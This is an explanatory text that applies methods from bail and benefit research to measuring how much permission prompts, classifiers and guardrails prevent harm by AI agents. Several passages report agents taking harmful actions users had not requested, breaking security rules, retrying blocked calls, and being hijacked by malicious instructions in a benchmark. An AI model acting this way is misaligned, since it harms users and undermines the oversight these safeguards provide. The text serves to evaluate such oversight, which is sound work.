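The design also depends on good records of outcomes. Courts routinely record when a released defendant fails to appear, and employers routinely report wages to the tax authorities. Nobody keeps comparable records of the damage agents do. A deleted file may go unnoticed for months, and a leaked document may never be traced to the command that leaked it. If the company in the example noticed only two thirds of the harms under each approver, the estimated harm rate of marginal actions would fall from 5% to 3.3%.

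The last row of the table suggests that a company that assigns approvers at random could also estimate how much blocking hinders agents' work, as well as how much harm it prevents. It would compare how often agents finish their tasks under strict and lenient approvers. This would resemble the research on bail and employment. Since a task can contain hundreds of actions, the company would have to assign each whole task to one approver. Otherwise an agent might meet both strict and lenient approvers during the same task, and the company couldn't tell which one had held it up.

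### Why courts and agencies suit the method

Courts and benefit agencies rotate cases among decision-makers for reasons such as fairness and an even workload, so researchers got something close to an experiment without having to arrange one. Defendants and applicants usually can't choose who decides their case, and each decision-maker handles cases from many different people.

Unlike a judge, the user who answers an agent's permission prompts normally gave it the task, so users don't share a common pool of cases. Someone who approves 99% of prompts may be careless, or may be working on a throwaway project where little can go wrong. The closest equivalent to a court is a company that sends actions from many agents to a pool of hired reviewers, or divides them at random between two versions of a classifier.

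Disability examiners averaged only about 250 of the studied initial decisions each over two years, and appeal judges averaged about 1,190 cases each over a decade. The studies had enough data because they combined thousands of examiners or well over a thousand judges. A classifier can decide far more cases than any judge, so an analyst could measure its leniency almost exactly. But a company may have only two or three classifiers to compare, so an unusual flaw in one could strongly affect the result.

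Deciding a disability claim also takes more effort than answering a permission prompt. In 2006, an initial disability decision took 131 days on average, and examiners followed a five-step procedure, using medical records and sometimes a doctor's advice. A user may answer a permission prompt in a second or two. Differences between users may therefore partly reflect who read the prompt, and are less likely than differences between examiners to reflect different judgements about the same evidence.

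## How can a proposed safeguard be tested on actions that lenient approvers let through?

A leniency design evaluates approvers already in use. Companies also have to judge safeguards they haven't switched on yet, such as a classifier that would block more than the current one. A lenient approver's log helps because it contains the outcomes of many actions that a stricter safeguard would have blocked. An analyst can run the new safeguard on the logged actions and count the harms caused by those it would have allowed.

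### How contraction works

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced this technique, *contraction*, as a way to compare a predictive model with human decision-makers, and tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. The name refers to shrinking the set of approved cases. Contraction requires decision-makers who differ in leniency but receive similar cases, and a proposed rule that gives each case a risk score. For agent actions, the steps are:

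1. Take all the actions that the most lenient approver received.
2. Leave the ones that this approver blocked as they are, since nobody knows what they would have done.
3. Use the proposed rule to rank the approved actions from riskiest to safest.
4. Block actions from the top of the ranking until the overall approval rate equals that of a stricter approver.
5. Count the harms among the actions still approved, divide by all the actions the lenient approver received, and compare the result with the stricter approver's harm rate per action received.

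In the running example, the lenient approver let through 9,700 of 10,000 actions, with 53 harms, and the strict approver let through 9,000, with 18 harms. To bring the approval rate down from 97% to 90%, the new classifier has to block

10,000 × (0.97 − 0.90) = 700

of the lenient approver's approved actions. Suppose 41 of the 700 riskiest, by the classifier's score, did harm. Then 12 harms remain, against 18 under the strict approver. Blocking 700 approved actions at random would have prevented only about four harms, so both the classifier and the strict approver do far better than chance.

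The analyst could also compare the classifier with the strict approver at the same number of harms instead of the same approval rate. Suppose the 420 actions the classifier rates riskiest include 35 of the 53 harms. Blocking only those 420 actions would leave 18 harms, the same number as under the strict approver, with 280 fewer blocks.

Every harm in this count is recorded in the log, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate the outcome of any action. The method also doesn't require monotonicity, because the strict approver and the classifier may disagree entirely about which 700 actions to block. Random assignment matters only for the comparison in the last step. If the strict approver had been assigned safer actions, it could have kept harms to 18 more easily than the classifier could.

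### The test on New York's bail judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used contraction to compare an algorithm with bail judges in New York City. The data covered 758,027 defendants who were arrested between 2008 and 2013 and faced a release decision. State law requires these judges to consider only whether a defendant will return to court, so the researchers trained the algorithm to predict missed court dates from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race.

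The algorithm learned from defendants whom judges had released, and the researchers tested it on a separate set of cases. An analyst of agent actions would also need to test a safeguard on actions that weren't used to build it. If engineers tune a classifier on last month's incidents, its success at catching those same incidents will overstate how well it catches new ones.

Which judge heard a case depended mostly on who was working that day, not on a lottery. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared judges only within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, and kept the 577 groups of cases that had at least five judges, which contained 56.5% of the sample. Within these groups, the researchers sorted the judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the researchers applied the algorithm to those releases.

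| Compared with the most lenient fifth | Judges' additional jailing | Fall in missed court dates | Additional jailing for the same fall, by algorithm | Fall with the same jailing, by algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 2.8 points | 20.1% |
| Average of the four stricter fifths | 13.0 points | 18.7% | 6.3 points | 32.9% |

The second fifth of judges could have achieved the same result with less than half the additional jailing if they had jailed defendants in order of predicted risk, or about twice the result with the same amount of jailing.

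The judges fell short because they chose their additional detainees from almost the whole range of risk. The algorithm would have chosen all of the second fifth's additional detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of the judges' choices came from that group. Judges across the city released 48.5% of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date.

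If reviewers of agent actions behave like these judges, a company could prevent more harm without blocking more actions. A leniency design alone would show that the strict approver in the example prevents 35 harms with 700 additional blocks, but not that a better ranking could prevent 41 with the same number.

### Whether the lenient approver deserves the credit

Contraction tests the lenient approver and the classifier together. The lenient approver removes some actions before the classifier ranks the rest, so a good result might come from the lenient approver's skill, especially if that approver has information that isn't in the log.

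Suppose one file deletion in ten removes a file that a colleague still needs. Those deletions have a 32% chance of doing harm, the rest have a 2% chance, and the log doesn't show which are which. A lenient reviewer who knows the team blocks all the dangerous ones, so the deletions she approves do harm 2% of the time. A strict reviewer who can't tell the two kinds apart approves fewer deletions, but 5% of them do harm. An analyst who tests the proposed classifier on the lenient reviewer's log would credit the classifier with a low harm rate that came from the reviewer's knowledge of the team.

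Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this by training a model only on defendants released by the most lenient judges, then using it to predict how often defendants released by stricter judges would miss court. If the lenient judges had been especially good at screening out bad risks, the predictions would have been too low for the stricter judges' releases, just as a prediction of 2% would be too low for the strict reviewer's deletions. The predictions closely matched the outcomes in all four stricter groups, at every level of risk.

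The researchers also looked at judges who released more people in some courts or months than in others. If a judge did this after noticing something reassuring that isn't in the file, those defendants should return to court more often than their records predict. They found no such pattern.

These checks make the objection less plausible for New York, but they don't rule it out. Two differences could cancel out in the first check. Lenient judges might read defendants better, while strict judges might release only the most reassuring of the defendants whose files look alike. The results also come from bail judges, so an analyst would have to repeat the check on a company's own reviewers. The check is least necessary when the lenient approver is a classifier, because a complete log then contains everything the classifier used.

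How much the objection matters also depends on how the company plans to use the classifier. If it will keep the lenient approver and add the classifier as a second check, it needs to test the combination, regardless of how much each contributes. Kleinberg and colleagues considered a similar policy, in which judges get a warning before releasing a high-risk defendant. If judges heeded every warning at a predicted risk of about 40% or more, jailing would rise by 2.9 percentage points and missed court dates would fall by 11.8%. But if the classifier will replace the lenient approver or work alongside other reviewers, the test result may not apply.

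### Contraction only tests stricter rules

Contraction can remove actions from the lenient approver's approved set but can't add any. In the running example, the analyst can therefore test a classifier only at approval rates up to 97%. The analyst also can't test a classifier on its own if it would allow any of the 300 actions that the lenient approver blocked, even if it approves fewer actions overall.

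Adding more approvers doesn't help test a safeguard on actions that every approver would block. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail whichever judge they get.

Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, including releasing some people whom the judges had jailed. They couldn't use contraction for this, so they assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. On that assumption, the algorithm would have cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people. They then assumed the worst case, in which everyone whom the most lenient judges would jail was certain to miss court if released. The algorithm still achieved 58.3%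 of the original gain, because most of the improvement came from jailing risky people whom the judges had released and whose behavior was therefore known.

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, regard contraction as a heuristic and use the decision-maker as an instrument instead. For cases with the same recorded features X, they estimate the rate of potential harm as

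P(Y\* = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With two approvers, this is the ratio from the earlier example, calculated separately for each type of action. However, Chen and colleagues apply the result to all cases of that type and not only to the marginal ones. A classifier that allows more than any existing approver could then be tested too.

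This requires the strong additional assumption that, within each type of action, the unrecorded facts that make approvers disagree are unrelated to harm. The assumption would fail if approvers disagreed mainly about deletions of a colleague's unfinished work, and those deletions were also the most harmful. Chen and colleagues consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong for many uses, and derive ranges for when those conditions fail. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* likewise obtains only ranges for an algorithm's performance when decision-makers see information that is missing from the data.

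Even for stricter rules, the accuracy of contraction depends on how many cases the most lenient approver handled. If the lenient approver in the example had received 1,000 actions instead of 10,000, the log would contain only about five harms, and how the classifier ranked a single one could change the conclusion. Even with 10,000 actions, the gap between 12 and 18 harms could be due to chance. Kleinberg and colleagues got more cases by pooling the most lenient fifth of judges. However, pooling lowers the highest approval rate that can be tested, since the group's average approval rate is below that of its most lenient member.

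### Shadow decisions

A classifier allows a simpler test than a judge does. The company can keep the lenient setting in force and run the new classifier alongside it, recording what the classifier would have decided without acting on it. These are *shadow decisions*. Every action that runs then has both a shadow decision and an outcome, so the analyst can calculate the harm rate of what the classifier would have blocked:

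P(Y\* = 1 | D = 1, S = 0) = harms among shadow-blocked actions that ran / number of shadow-blocked actions that ran

Here S is the shadow decision, with 0 for a block.

Suppose the company sets the classifier's threshold so that it would have blocked 420 of the 9,700 actions that ran, and 35 of those 420 did harm. The harm rate among the blocked actions is 8.3%, so the classifier would have stopped 11 harmless actions for each harmful one, compared with 19 for the strict approver.

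The company can make this calculation without a strict approver, random assignment or monotonicity. It also learns which actions the classifier would have blocked, which a leniency design can't show. Engineers can review the 385 false alarms for mistakes they could correct, and the 18 harmful actions the classifier would have missed.

An analyst can also *replay* a classifier on an old log if the log contains everything the classifier would have seen. A company can then compare many classifiers or thresholds on the same actions, including classifiers that didn't exist when the actions ran. If the classifier is a language model that gives varying answers to the same input, the analyst can run it several times on each action and use the share of runs in which it blocks the action.

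The best logs for replay come from settings where almost every action runs. For example, sessions where a user has turned off permission checks have no 97% ceiling. But users may turn off checks mainly where little can go wrong, so the harm rate in those sessions might underestimate the rate in other sessions.

### What shadow tests and replays have found

Developers already run guardrails in shadow mode before enforcing them, mostly to find false alarms. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a checker for a production agent system whose checks include looking for repetitive text as a sign of fabricated content. The checker raised no false alarms in an offline test of four cases, but on its first production run in shadow mode it wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten legitimate sources shared. In enforcing mode, this mistake would have recurred every day. The developers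 fixed it the same day, and the checker raised no alarms over the next 26 days of the shadow test.

The trial was useful for finding a false alarm, but it can't show how much harm the checker would prevent. With no alarms in 26 days, there were no shadow-blocked cases from which to calculate a harm rate. The lack of alarms could mean that there was nothing to catch or that the checker missed something.

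A shadow test that does produce blocks still needs a record of which actions did harm. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes another production guardrail, uses disagreements between shadow and active policies to pick examples for investigation. It warns that the rate of disagreement is not an error rate, because the active policy may be wrong. Estimating errors requires cases with known answers or an independently judged sample.

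Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested a guardrail on tool calls that agents had already made. The guardrail, LeanGuard, checks each call against written rules, such as a requirement to look up a flight before cancelling it. They had five models each work through 278 simulated customer-service tasks without any guardrail, then applied the rules to the logs. The rules would have blocked hundreds of calls, but only 33 of these had executed and changed anything. For example, 312 calls changed nothing because they were invalid, often because the agent tried to use a tool that belonged to the customer. A count of blocks would therefore greatly overstate what the guardrail prevented.

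The 33 calls broke rules, but some may have done no harm. Changing a phone line before checking the customer's identity breaks a rule but hurts nobody if the customer is genuine. To get a harm rate, someone would have to examine what each call did.

A guardrail's own rules also make a poor standard for comparing it with others. Sankar and colleagues measured the share of episodes in which a call that LeanGuard forbids took effect. It was 2.0% without a guardrail, 1.6% and 2.6% under two rival guardrails, and 0% under LeanGuard. As the researchers acknowledge, LeanGuard's figure is zero by construction, because it lets through only the calls that pass its own rules. A fair comparison would need a record of harm that doesn't depend on any of the guardrails.

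The replay also lacked some information that the guardrail uses in live operation. Many rules require the customer's confirmation, which a separate confirmation screen records. The unguarded runs had no such screen, so the analysts couldn't check consent and found only 13 calls that lacked authority. In live runs, with twice as many episodes, LeanGuard stopped 572 such calls, including 338 changes that the customer hadn't confirmed. Some of the difference may come from agents retrying blocked calls, but a replay without records of consent was bound to miss many violations.

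### When a replay gives the wrong answer

An analyst can't replay a human approver on old actions, because the approver may have forgotten what she knew at the time or learned how the actions turned out. She could instead record shadow decisions on new actions, but she might pay less attention if she knew they had no effect. To measure what her blocks prevent, a company would still need to compare her real decisions with a more lenient approver's. The company can then use contraction to check whether a classifier would do better than her at the same approval rate, since contraction replays only the classifier.

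Even a classifier's replay can mislead, because a real block changes what the agent does next. A shadow decision lets the action run, but after a real block the agent might find a safer route or try something worse. Either way, the later events in the log wouldn't have happened. If an agent tries to upload the same file ten times, a replay may count ten blocks when the agent would have stopped trying after the first real one.

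One remedy is to count only the first block in each task. Sankar and colleagues did this on a second benchmark, DTap, which includes ordinary tasks and attempts to hijack the agent with malicious instructions. They ran each case with and without LeanGuard from the same starting point, with the model always choosing its most likely next word. The two runs should then match until the first block. They did in 82.8% of pairs, and the researchers used only those pairs.

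LeanGuard would have stopped at least one call in 72.6% of the attacks and 76.2% of the ordinary tasks. It would have stopped calls in so many ordinary tasks because the researchers had given the agents permission to read data but not to change it. Counting first blocks makes the replay more accurate up to the first block, but doesn't show what the agent would have done afterwards.

Logs also go out of date when the agent's model changes. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents broke security or safety requirements in 52% of runs with GPT-4o and 20% with GPT-5, on the same customer-service benchmark that Sankar and colleagues used first. The same guardrail, replayed on the older model's log, would seem to prevent far more violations than it would with the newer model on the same tasks.

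## What can be inferred about actions that every approver blocks?

In the running example, every approver blocks the same 300 of every 10,000 proposed actions. These actions cancel out when the leniency design compares strict and lenient approvers, and contraction leaves them blocked, so neither method estimates what they would have done.

The lenient approver's log does set some limits. With 53 harms in 10,000 proposed actions, the average potential harm lies between 0.53%, if none of the 300 blocked actions was dangerous, and 3.53%, if all of them were. In general, an approver with leniency p and observed harm H(p) per proposed action gives the range

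H(p) ≤ P(Y\* = 1) ≤ H(p) + (1 − p)

The strict approver's log gives a range of 0.18% to 10.18%, which doesn't narrow the estimate here. Kolesár and colleagues show that with random assignment and the exclusion restriction, the narrowest range the data support is the overlap of all the approvers' ranges. Also assuming monotonicity doesn't narrow it further. If approvers disagree about which actions to block, the overlap may be narrower than the most lenient approver's range, because other approvers have let through some of what that approver blocked.

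The range is only three percentage points wide, but it covers every possibility for the 300 actions, from all harmless to all harmful. To narrow it further, an analyst has to assume something about how those actions compare with the ones that ran.

### Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone

If a bail judge released everyone and cases were randomly assigned, the misconduct rate in her cases would be close to the average for all defendants, including those every other judge would detain. Arnold and colleagues call this hypothetical judge "supremely lenient". New York had no such judge, so they estimated her misconduct rate by extrapolating from how misconduct rates varied with leniency among the real judges.

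They needed the average to measure racial discrimination. They wanted to compare the release rates of black and white defendants who would behave equally well if released, which requires each group's average risk of misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime), including the people whom judges detained. The data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges, who released 73% of defendants.

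For each judge, the researchers calculated the share of defendants released and the misconduct rate among those released, separately for black and white defendants. They adjusted both rates for the court and the time of the hearing, then plotted the misconduct rate against the release rate. More lenient judges tended to have higher misconduct rates. From these points, the researchers estimated the misconduct rate at a release rate of 100% using a straight line, a quadratic curve and a local linear fit, which relies mostly on the judges closest to full release.

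| Misconduct rate | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Among released defendants | about 27% | about 33% |
| All defendants, straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% |
| All defendants, quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% |
| All defendants, local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| All defendants, range without extrapolation | 20.4% to 43.7% | 23.1% to 53.6% |

The choice of shape didn't change the main conclusion. White defendants' release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than black defendants', and 4.2 to 5.4 points of this gap remained after the researchers accounted for differences in risk.

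The ranges in the last row use only the overall release and misconduct rates. Kolesár and colleagues narrowed them to between 28.1% and 39.2% for white defendants and between 32.3% and 43.5% for black defendants by taking the overlap of individual judges' ranges. The extrapolated values fall inside these narrower ranges, except for the local linear estimate for black defendants, which is 0.1 percentage points above the upper limit, well within sampling error.

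The shape of the fitted curve matters much more for the detained defendants alone. When Kolesár and colleagues repeated the extrapolations, the straight line put the average misconduct rate for all black defendants at 40.0% and the local linear fit put it at 43.6%. For the detained, the same fits imply rates of 56.3% and 68.3%. Judges detained about 30% of black defendants, so any error in the overall average becomes more than three times as large when all of it is assigned to the detained.

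Arnold and colleagues also tested the method on a quantity they already knew. They used recorded characteristics to predict misconduct for every defendant, released or detained. Then they hid the predictions for the detained, extrapolated from the released, and compared the result with the average prediction for all defendants. All three shapes gave close estimates. A company could run the same test with a classifier's risk scores, which it can calculate for both blocked and approved actions. Passing would show that extrapolation works for the dangers the classifier can recognise, but extrapolation might still fail for others.

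The method doesn't require monotonicity. In a simple model from Arnold and colleagues, judges rank defendants differently and some predict misconduct better than others. The straight line still gives the right average if skill is unrelated to leniency, and the quadratic does if average skill changes steadily with leniency. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull later used the same extrapolation in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024) to correct a prediction algorithm for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. The corrected algorithm also removed racial disparities, and its mean squared error was 12.1% lower than a conventional algorithm's.

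### From 97% approval to 100%

For agent actions, the simplest extrapolation draws a straight line through the harm per proposed action, which is 0.18% at 90% approval and 0.53% at 97%. The line rises by 0.05 points for each additional point of leniency, so at full approval it reaches

0.53% + 3 × 0.05% = 0.68%

This is 68 harms in 10,000 actions, or 15 more than the lenient approver's 53. The line therefore predicts that 15 of the 300 always-blocked actions would have done harm, a rate of 5%. The marginal actions have the same rate because a straight line has the same slope everywhere.

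Arnold and colleagues' plot uses misconduct per *released* defendant, which corresponds to harm per approved action. That rate is 0.20% for the strict approver and 0.55% for the lenient one. A line through these two points reaches 0.69% at full approval, or about 16 harms among the 300. The two measures must be equal at full approval, since every proposed action is then approved. The estimates differ slightly because a straight line in Arnold and colleagues' plot means that the marginal harm rate rises steadily with leniency.

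Adding the middle approver, who approves 94% of actions with 26 harms, makes a larger difference.

| Assumption | Harm if every action ran | Harmful actions among the 300 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 300 is harmful | 0.53% | 0 |
| Line through strict and lenient approvers | 0.68% | 15 (5%) |
| Line through middle and lenient approvers | 0.80% | 27 (9%) |
| Quadratic through all three approvers | 0.98% | 45 (15%) |
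| One in five is harmful | 1.13% | 60 (20%) |
| All of the 300 are harmful | 3.53% | 300 (100%) |

The first line fits the middle approver poorly, predicting a harm rate of 0.38% at 94% approval when the observed rate is 0.26%. But the data don't show whether harm keeps rising at its latest pace, which gives 27 harmful actions, or keeps accelerating, which gives 45. Because the always-blocked actions are only 3% of the total, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the extrapolated average changes their estimated harm rate by 3.3 percentage points.

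The first line also can't be right at lower approval rates, since it reaches zero harm at 86.4% approval and would be negative below that, so the true curve must bend upward somewhere. If the marginal harm rate never falls as leniency rises, the lines give minimums, and at least 15 of the 300 actions are harmful, or at least 27 if we include the middle approver. That assumption is reasonable when approvers can recognise danger, but they can't always do so.

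### Overrides of an algorithm

Extrapolation works better when some approvers approve almost everything. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses this to study bail judges who see an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges jailed 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

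To find out whether these overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. But the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges jailed. So the researchers took all defendants with risk scores up to a certain cutoff, plotted the judges' release and misconduct rates within that group, and extended the line to a 100% release rate. This gave the misconduct rate if the algorithm released everyone up to the cutoff. Repeating this at other cutoffs gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at release rates from just under 70% to 100%.

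At each judge's own release rate, misconduct averaged 2.4 percentage points higher under the judge's release decisions than under the algorithm's. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it didn't have.

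These results depend less on the shape of the line than the New York averages do. At the lower risk scores, at least one judge usually released everyone, so the line needed little or no extension. Angelova and colleagues also tried extending it only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and assuming the best or worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. If they had made the same best and worst assumptions without using the differences between judges, any share of judges from 0% to 98% would have been possible.

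A company whose reviewers can overrule a classifier could do the same. Suppose the classifier rates 8,000 of the 10,000 actions as low-risk, and the lenient approver lets 7,990 of those run. Only ten outcomes are missing, so the company knows the average harm of low-risk actions to within about an eighth of a percentage point. But the other 290 always-blocked actions are among the 2,000 that the classifier rates as riskier, so the line must still be extrapolated a long way for that group.

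The study also gives a reason to doubt that always-blocked actions must be the most dangerous. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, but the extrapolated rate for all defendants was only 14.7%. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, this implies a rate of about 9% for those they detained. The 9% is very imprecise because the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point. Still, defendants released by more lenient judges in this city did not have higher misconduct rates, although they would have if judges had released the safest defendants first. If reviewers of agent actions are equally poor at spotting danger, the 300 always-blocked actions could be safer than the straight line suggests.

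### Applying the marginal rate to every action

Instead of extending a line, an analyst could assume that the harm rate of the marginal actions holds for all actions. The formula that Chen and colleagues use for testing classifiers does this within each recorded type of action. They prove that it gives the right answer exactly when

Cov( Cov(D, Z | X, U), P(Y\* = 1 | X, U) | X ) = 0

X is again an action's recorded features, U is its unrecorded features, and the inner covariance measures how much the decision depends on the approver. This means that whatever makes approvers disagree must be unrelated to harm.

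With a strict and a lenient approver, the choice of approver matters only for marginal actions. The condition then means that marginal actions are, on average, exactly as dangerous as all actions of the same type. Chen and colleagues give three cases in which it holds:

- The recorded features include everything that helps predict harm.
- The unrecorded facts that influence approvers are independent of the ones that influence harm.
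- Each unrecorded fact changes every approver's chance of approving by the same amount.

In the running example, if all 10,000 actions count as one type, the condition implies a harm rate of 5%, or 500 harmful actions. But at most 353 can be harmful, even if every always-blocked action is, so the condition does not hold. It fails because the approvers agree about the 9,000 safest actions, which caused only 18 harms, and disagree about more dangerous ones. The straight line applied the same 5% only to the 300 actions with unknown outcomes.

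The condition might still hold within narrower types of action, such as deletions of files the agent created. An analyst can check each type by comparing the marginal harm rate with the highest average rate consistent with the data. Extrapolation isn't necessarily safe for a type that passes, since the range of consistent averages may be wide.

When the condition fails, Chen and colleagues' method gives a range, which outside knowledge can narrow. Suppose engineers can show that no proposed action has more than a 20% chance of doing harm, whatever the log leaves out. The highest possible average then falls from 3.53% to

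0.53% + 3% × 0.2 = 1.13%

which means at most 60 harmful actions among the 300. The range may also be more useful than the exact formula for training a classifier. In a test on 10,459 home loan applications with ten simulated loan officers, classifiers trained on the ranges predicted repayment more accurately than those trained on the formula. This was true even when the simulation satisfied the condition, perhaps because the ratio of two covariances is hard to estimate reliably.

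### Fixed rules and the worst outcomes

Extrapolation assumes that a slightly more lenient approver would allow the always-blocked actions next. This is plausible for bail judges who weigh similar facts but set different thresholds. But agents also face fixed rules, which stop certain actions however lenient the approver is.

In Claude Code, for example, an organisation can write *deny rules* that block an action before it reaches the classifier. Anthropic recommends them for actions that must never run, regardless of what the user wants or how the classifier is configured, and nobody can override them. However, developers can add exceptions to the organisation's softer block rules. Differences between developers may therefore provide evidence about actions that the softer rules block, but not about those that deny rules block.

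If organisations reserve deny rules for the most dangerous categories, such as commands that erase production databases, the harm curve could rise steeply at the end. Comparing strict and lenient approvers would not reveal this, since none of them decides on such actions. In the example, 60 of the 300 actions might be harmful when the straight line predicts 15. The curve could instead flatten, because a fixed rule ignores context. For example, a rule against all commands on production servers would also block harmless status checks.

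An analyst who knows why each action was blocked can at least separate the two groups. Suppose 200 of the 300 always-blocked actions broke a fixed rule, and the approvers blocked the other 100 on their own judgement. The straight line then applies only to those 100, and predicts that five of them would have been harmful. Any number of the other 200 could also have been harmful, so the total is between 5 and 205.

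The number of always-blocked actions also depends on how many different approvers there are. If the same classifier reviews every action at the same threshold, every action it blocks is always-blocked, and there are no differences between approvers to extrapolate from.

Even a correct count of harmful actions could miss most of the damage if the ones that every approver blocks would have been unusually harmful. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates the range of *tail risks* consistent with selectively labelled data. It measures tail risk using conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the 1% with the largest losses.

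In the running example, the costliest 1% is 100 actions. The lenient approver's 53 harms cost $37,000 in total, so if the always-blocked actions are all harmless, the costliest 100 actions cost an average of $370 each. If at least 100 of the always-blocked actions would each have cost $1 million, that average is $1 million. Fitting a straight line to the number of harms can't narrow this range. *Hidden Tails* also ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty learning each one would remove relative to the cost of learning it, which could help a company decide which blocked actions to investigate or run on a copy of its systems.

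### Small changes in leniency

Most companies don't plan to approve everything, and may only want to loosen their approvals a little. How well a company can predict the effect from the data depends on whether the new approval rate is within the range already observed. If the company raises the lenient approver's rate from 97% to 98%, it will run 100 actions that every approver has so far blocked. The straight line predicts five harms, but the data are consistent with any number from 0 to 100.

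Raising the strict approver's approval rate to 97% stays within the observed range, but it isn't the same as sending the actions to the lenient approver. The same was true of the prosecutors in Massachusetts. Kolesár and colleagues found an even sharper contrast in the New York bail data. They estimated how many of the additional people released would commit misconduct if a quota made the strictest 90% of judges release as large a share of defendants as the most lenient 10%.

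| Policy and assumption | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Send all cases to the most lenient tenth | 53.2% | 56.6% |
| Quota, with no assumption about whom judges would add | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| Quota, with additional releases riskier than current ones and safer than those still detained | 32.3% to 66.5% | 26.2% to 77.2% |
| Quota, with limited disagreement between judges | 44.9% to 58.0% | 35.7% to 76.9% |

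The quota alone gives no information because strict judges could meet it by releasing people whom no judge has released before. The last row limits how often this can happen by assuming that strict judges under the quota would detain, on average, at most 2.5% of the black defendants and 2.1% of the white defendants whom the most lenient tenth of judges would release. Kolesár and colleagues based these limits on an appeal court in São Paulo, where several judges rule on each case, so their disagreements are on record. New York's bail judges may disagree more often, and sampling error makes all the ranges wider.

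For agent actions, the limit on disagreement would have to be much tighter. Suppose the strict approver, when asked to approve 97%, keeps approving the same 9,000 actions and adds 700 more. If it still blocks 97 (1%) of the 9,700 actions that the lenient approver allows, it must approve 97 always-blocked actions in place of those marginal ones. The additional harms could then range from 0 to 132, compared with 35 if the two approvers agreed completely. Even if they disagreed on 0.2%, or 19 actions, the range would be 16 to 54. Disagreement matters more here than in New York because so few actions are harmful that replacing a handful can change the total.

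A company can measure the disagreement more directly than Kolesár and colleagues could. It can give the strict approver its new instructions and collect that approver's shadow decisions on the actions that go to the lenient approver. The company can then count how many of these actions the strict approver would still block, and how many of the 300 always-blocked actions it would now let through.

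## Are agent actions assigned to approvers at random?

Agent actions are usually not assigned to approvers at random, because most people approve only their own agents' actions and choose how strictly to check them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can do nearly anything a shell can.

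Users who choose to be lenient differ from strict ones in other ways. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they do so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they may catch some damage that a beginner would miss. Tasks differ as well. Among agents that outside developers build on Anthropic's models, people are involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

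Even small differences of this kind can distort a leniency estimate. Suppose the two approvers in the running example are groups of users who supervise their own agents, and the lenient group mostly works on throwaway projects. The 9,000 safest actions then cause only four harms in the lenient group instead of 18. The 700 marginal actions still cause 35 harms, so the lenient group's total is 39, and the formula gives

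(39 − 18) / 700 = 3%

although the true rate is 5%. If the lenient users are instead experts who take on harder tasks, and their 9,000 safest actions cause 46 harms, the formula gives 9%. In general,

estimated rate = true rate + (difference in harm from actions both would approve) / (difference in leniency)

where both differences are per proposed action. Dividing by a difference in leniency of 0.07 multiplies any imbalance by about 14.

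### The flagged sessions

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real use and found that serious harm was less common under auto mode. The comparison used sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harmful actions at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

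Auto mode was not yet the default, so its users had chosen it. They may have been more careful than other users or had less dangerous work. Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from commands that an allow rule let through without a prompt. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, so part of the gap could reflect those rules rather than what people approve when asked.

The restriction to flagged sessions causes another problem, because the pipeline may not flag the same share of sessions in both modes. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, and missed no serious harm. The share of *all* sessions with serious unrequested harm would then be

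manual: 1% × 6.3% = 0.063%

auto mode: 3% × 2.4% = 0.072%

and auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic's post doesn't give the actual flagging rates. If they were similar, the gap would be hard to explain by flagging alone, but the difference between the users would remain.

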